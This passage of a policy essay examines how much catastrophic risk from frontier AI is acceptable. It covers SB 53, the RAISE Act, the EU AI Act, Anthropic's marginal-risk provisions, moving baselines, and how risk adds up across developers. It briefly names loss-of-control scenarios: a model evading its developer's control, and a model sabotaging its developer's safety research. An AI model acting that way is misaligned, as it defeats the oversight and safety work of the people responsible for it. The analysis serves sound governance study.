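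Nobody can ask 8 billion people for individual consent, but people tolerate more risk when they choose it. According to TU Delft's figures, the yearly chance of death is about 1 in 100 for mountain climbing, which people choose, and 1 in a million for a nearby factory, which others impose on them. The risk from AI is somewhere between chosen and imposed. Millions of people choose to use AI and many others may benefit from its medical discoveries, but none of them can opt out of a pandemic that AI helped cause.

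There is little evidence of how much risk people would tolerate. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts surveyed in autumn 2024. They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has exceeded one. They also saw a danger that companies would underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. But they did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold, and the survey included no question about how much risk was tolerable.

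### What the laws fix

The main laws on frontier AI specify the size of harm in more detail than its probability. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in one of several ways, such as expert-level help with a weapon or a model evading its developer's control. HSE's reference point also starts at 50 deaths, but HSE sets a maximum frequency for such an accident. SB 53 does not specify how likely the harm must be for the risk to count as material or for a developer to have to stop.

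SB 53 instead requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses these risks, and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The state can therefore penalise a developer for ignoring its own acceptance criterion, but not for choosing a lax one. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same figures for catastrophic harm, because OpenAI wrote it to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic" only for far larger harms, and Anthropic deals with the legal definition in separate documents. An accident that killed 60 people could be catastrophic under California's law but fall far below the level this policy addresses.

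New York came closer to setting a standard for acceptance. In 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned developers from deploying a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have decided whether a residual risk was too high, although the bill set no maximum probability. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

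Illinois has a similar law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the state is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can find that a developer has not followed its framework, which is valuable given the gaps in Anthropic's safeguards. But without a legal limit on probability, the auditor has no public standard for judging whether a risk the developer accepted was too high.

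The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but sets no figure for either. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold determines who has duties, not how safe a model must be. Koessler and colleagues note that risk management for these models must be proportionate to the risks and take their severity and probability into account. Developers of high-risk AI systems, a separate category, must reduce the residual risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", but the Act gives no number for acceptable risk.

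Developers set their own criteria for accepting risk under the EU's Code of Practice, but the EU's AI Office can ultimately order a developer to withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. The office can therefore overrule a company's decision to accept a risk, which California's attorney general cannot do. The AI Act doesn't specify what probability of 50 deaths, or of a million, should lead the office to use this power.

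### Marginal risk and moving baselines

A developer that can't show that its risk is low may argue that the world would be about as dangerous without its model. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline, such as rivals' models. Anthropic's policy formally includes this argument. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. It dropped this promise because it worried that the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

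The argument comes with conditions. If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and goes ahead partly because of a marginal comparison, it has to disclose:

- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
- how much this comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation.

If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also give their approval. Together with Anthropic's promise to acknowledge significant absolute risks, these disclosures should let a reader tell whether Anthropic is claiming that its models are safe or only that they are no worse than others.

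Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, expected complaints. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he notes that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its commitments if rivals did not make similar ones, although readers could easily think it had bound itself. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how that exception grew. The first policy (2023) mentioned only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Under the third, Anthropic starts with weaker future commitments and adopts stronger ones if it has a clear lead or its competitors adopt them.

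Williams and Freund, AI governance researchers at GovAI, were at first mainly worried that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but came to think this was better than leaving in place a promise it would not have kept. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have avoided a pause by claiming that its marginal risk was small, which would have given it a reason to make that claim even if it was false. But they also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that by its own logic it should push harder for regulation. In November, Anthropic's chief executive published proposed principles for AI legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk is not fixed and depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.

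Judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, is right for some decisions. If another company has already published a model that anyone can download, and it gives the same help with a virus, withholding a similar model prevents few attacks. The comparison is misleading when two developers each use the other's release to justify their own. Suppose that either of two models alone would create a yearly pandemic risk of 10 in a million, and that both together would create 11 in a million, because most attackers who succeeded with one would also have succeeded with the other. Each developer can truthfully say that it adds only 1 in a million to the risk from its rival's release. If each formally accepts only that amount, they have accepted 2 in a million between them, and nobody has accepted the other 9 in a million, which would also disappear if neither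 released its model.

The argument is also weaker for loss of control than for misuse. An attacker needs only one helpful model, so a second may add little risk. But a model that sabotages its own developer's safety research is no less dangerous because another company's model might do the same. Unless the two failures would occur together, the total risk is roughly the sum of both.

A baseline that moves with the market can hide a steady increase in risk. Suppose the first model carries a risk of 1 in a million a year, and every developer may release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one available. If every developer obeys this rule but uses the full allowance, the 49th model after the first carries more than 100 times its risk, or about 1 in 10,000 a year.

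A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI compares some of the help its models give with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023 for one part of its threshold for new weapons. A fixed date shows the whole increase in risk since then, but it doesn't show what would change if one company withheld its next model. A developer would need both comparisons to show how dangerous the world has become and how much its own decision can change that.

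### Adding up what each company accepts

Even developers that reject marginal comparisons can create a large risk together, because the risks each one accepts add up across companies, as they do over repeated deployments. If a hundred models each have an independent 1 in a million chance of starting a pandemic in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 10,000, the same as the invented developer's risk before it added safeguards.

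Aviation regulators deal with this by dividing a total limit among the hundred kinds of failure. Dutch engineers did something similar for industrial sites. In the formula that TU Delft gives, doubling the number of sites halves the accident frequency permitted at each one. If a government set Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million for all frontier AI, and a hundred models shared it equally, each would get 1 in 10 billion. Each new model would reduce the share of those already in use, so a developer could exceed its limit because a competitor had released a model.

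Somebody would have to divide the total among developers, and no company can do that for its rivals. A national regulator could do it for the developers in its territory, but the risk from models elsewhere would use up part of the same total. Governments would therefore have to agree on how much risk each country's developers may add. They would probably disagree about whether a newcomer deserves the same share as a company with a better safety record.

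Adding up the risks is easier than dividing a limit, but it requires comparable figures. For this reason, Singapore's cybersecurity agency encourages operators of critical infrastructure to use the same scale. The EU's AI Office receives risk reports from several frontier developers and could estimate a total if each gave the probability of the same harm over the same period. However, the Code of Practice lets developers use different formats, including words, and ratings such as "low" and "acceptable" can't be added together.
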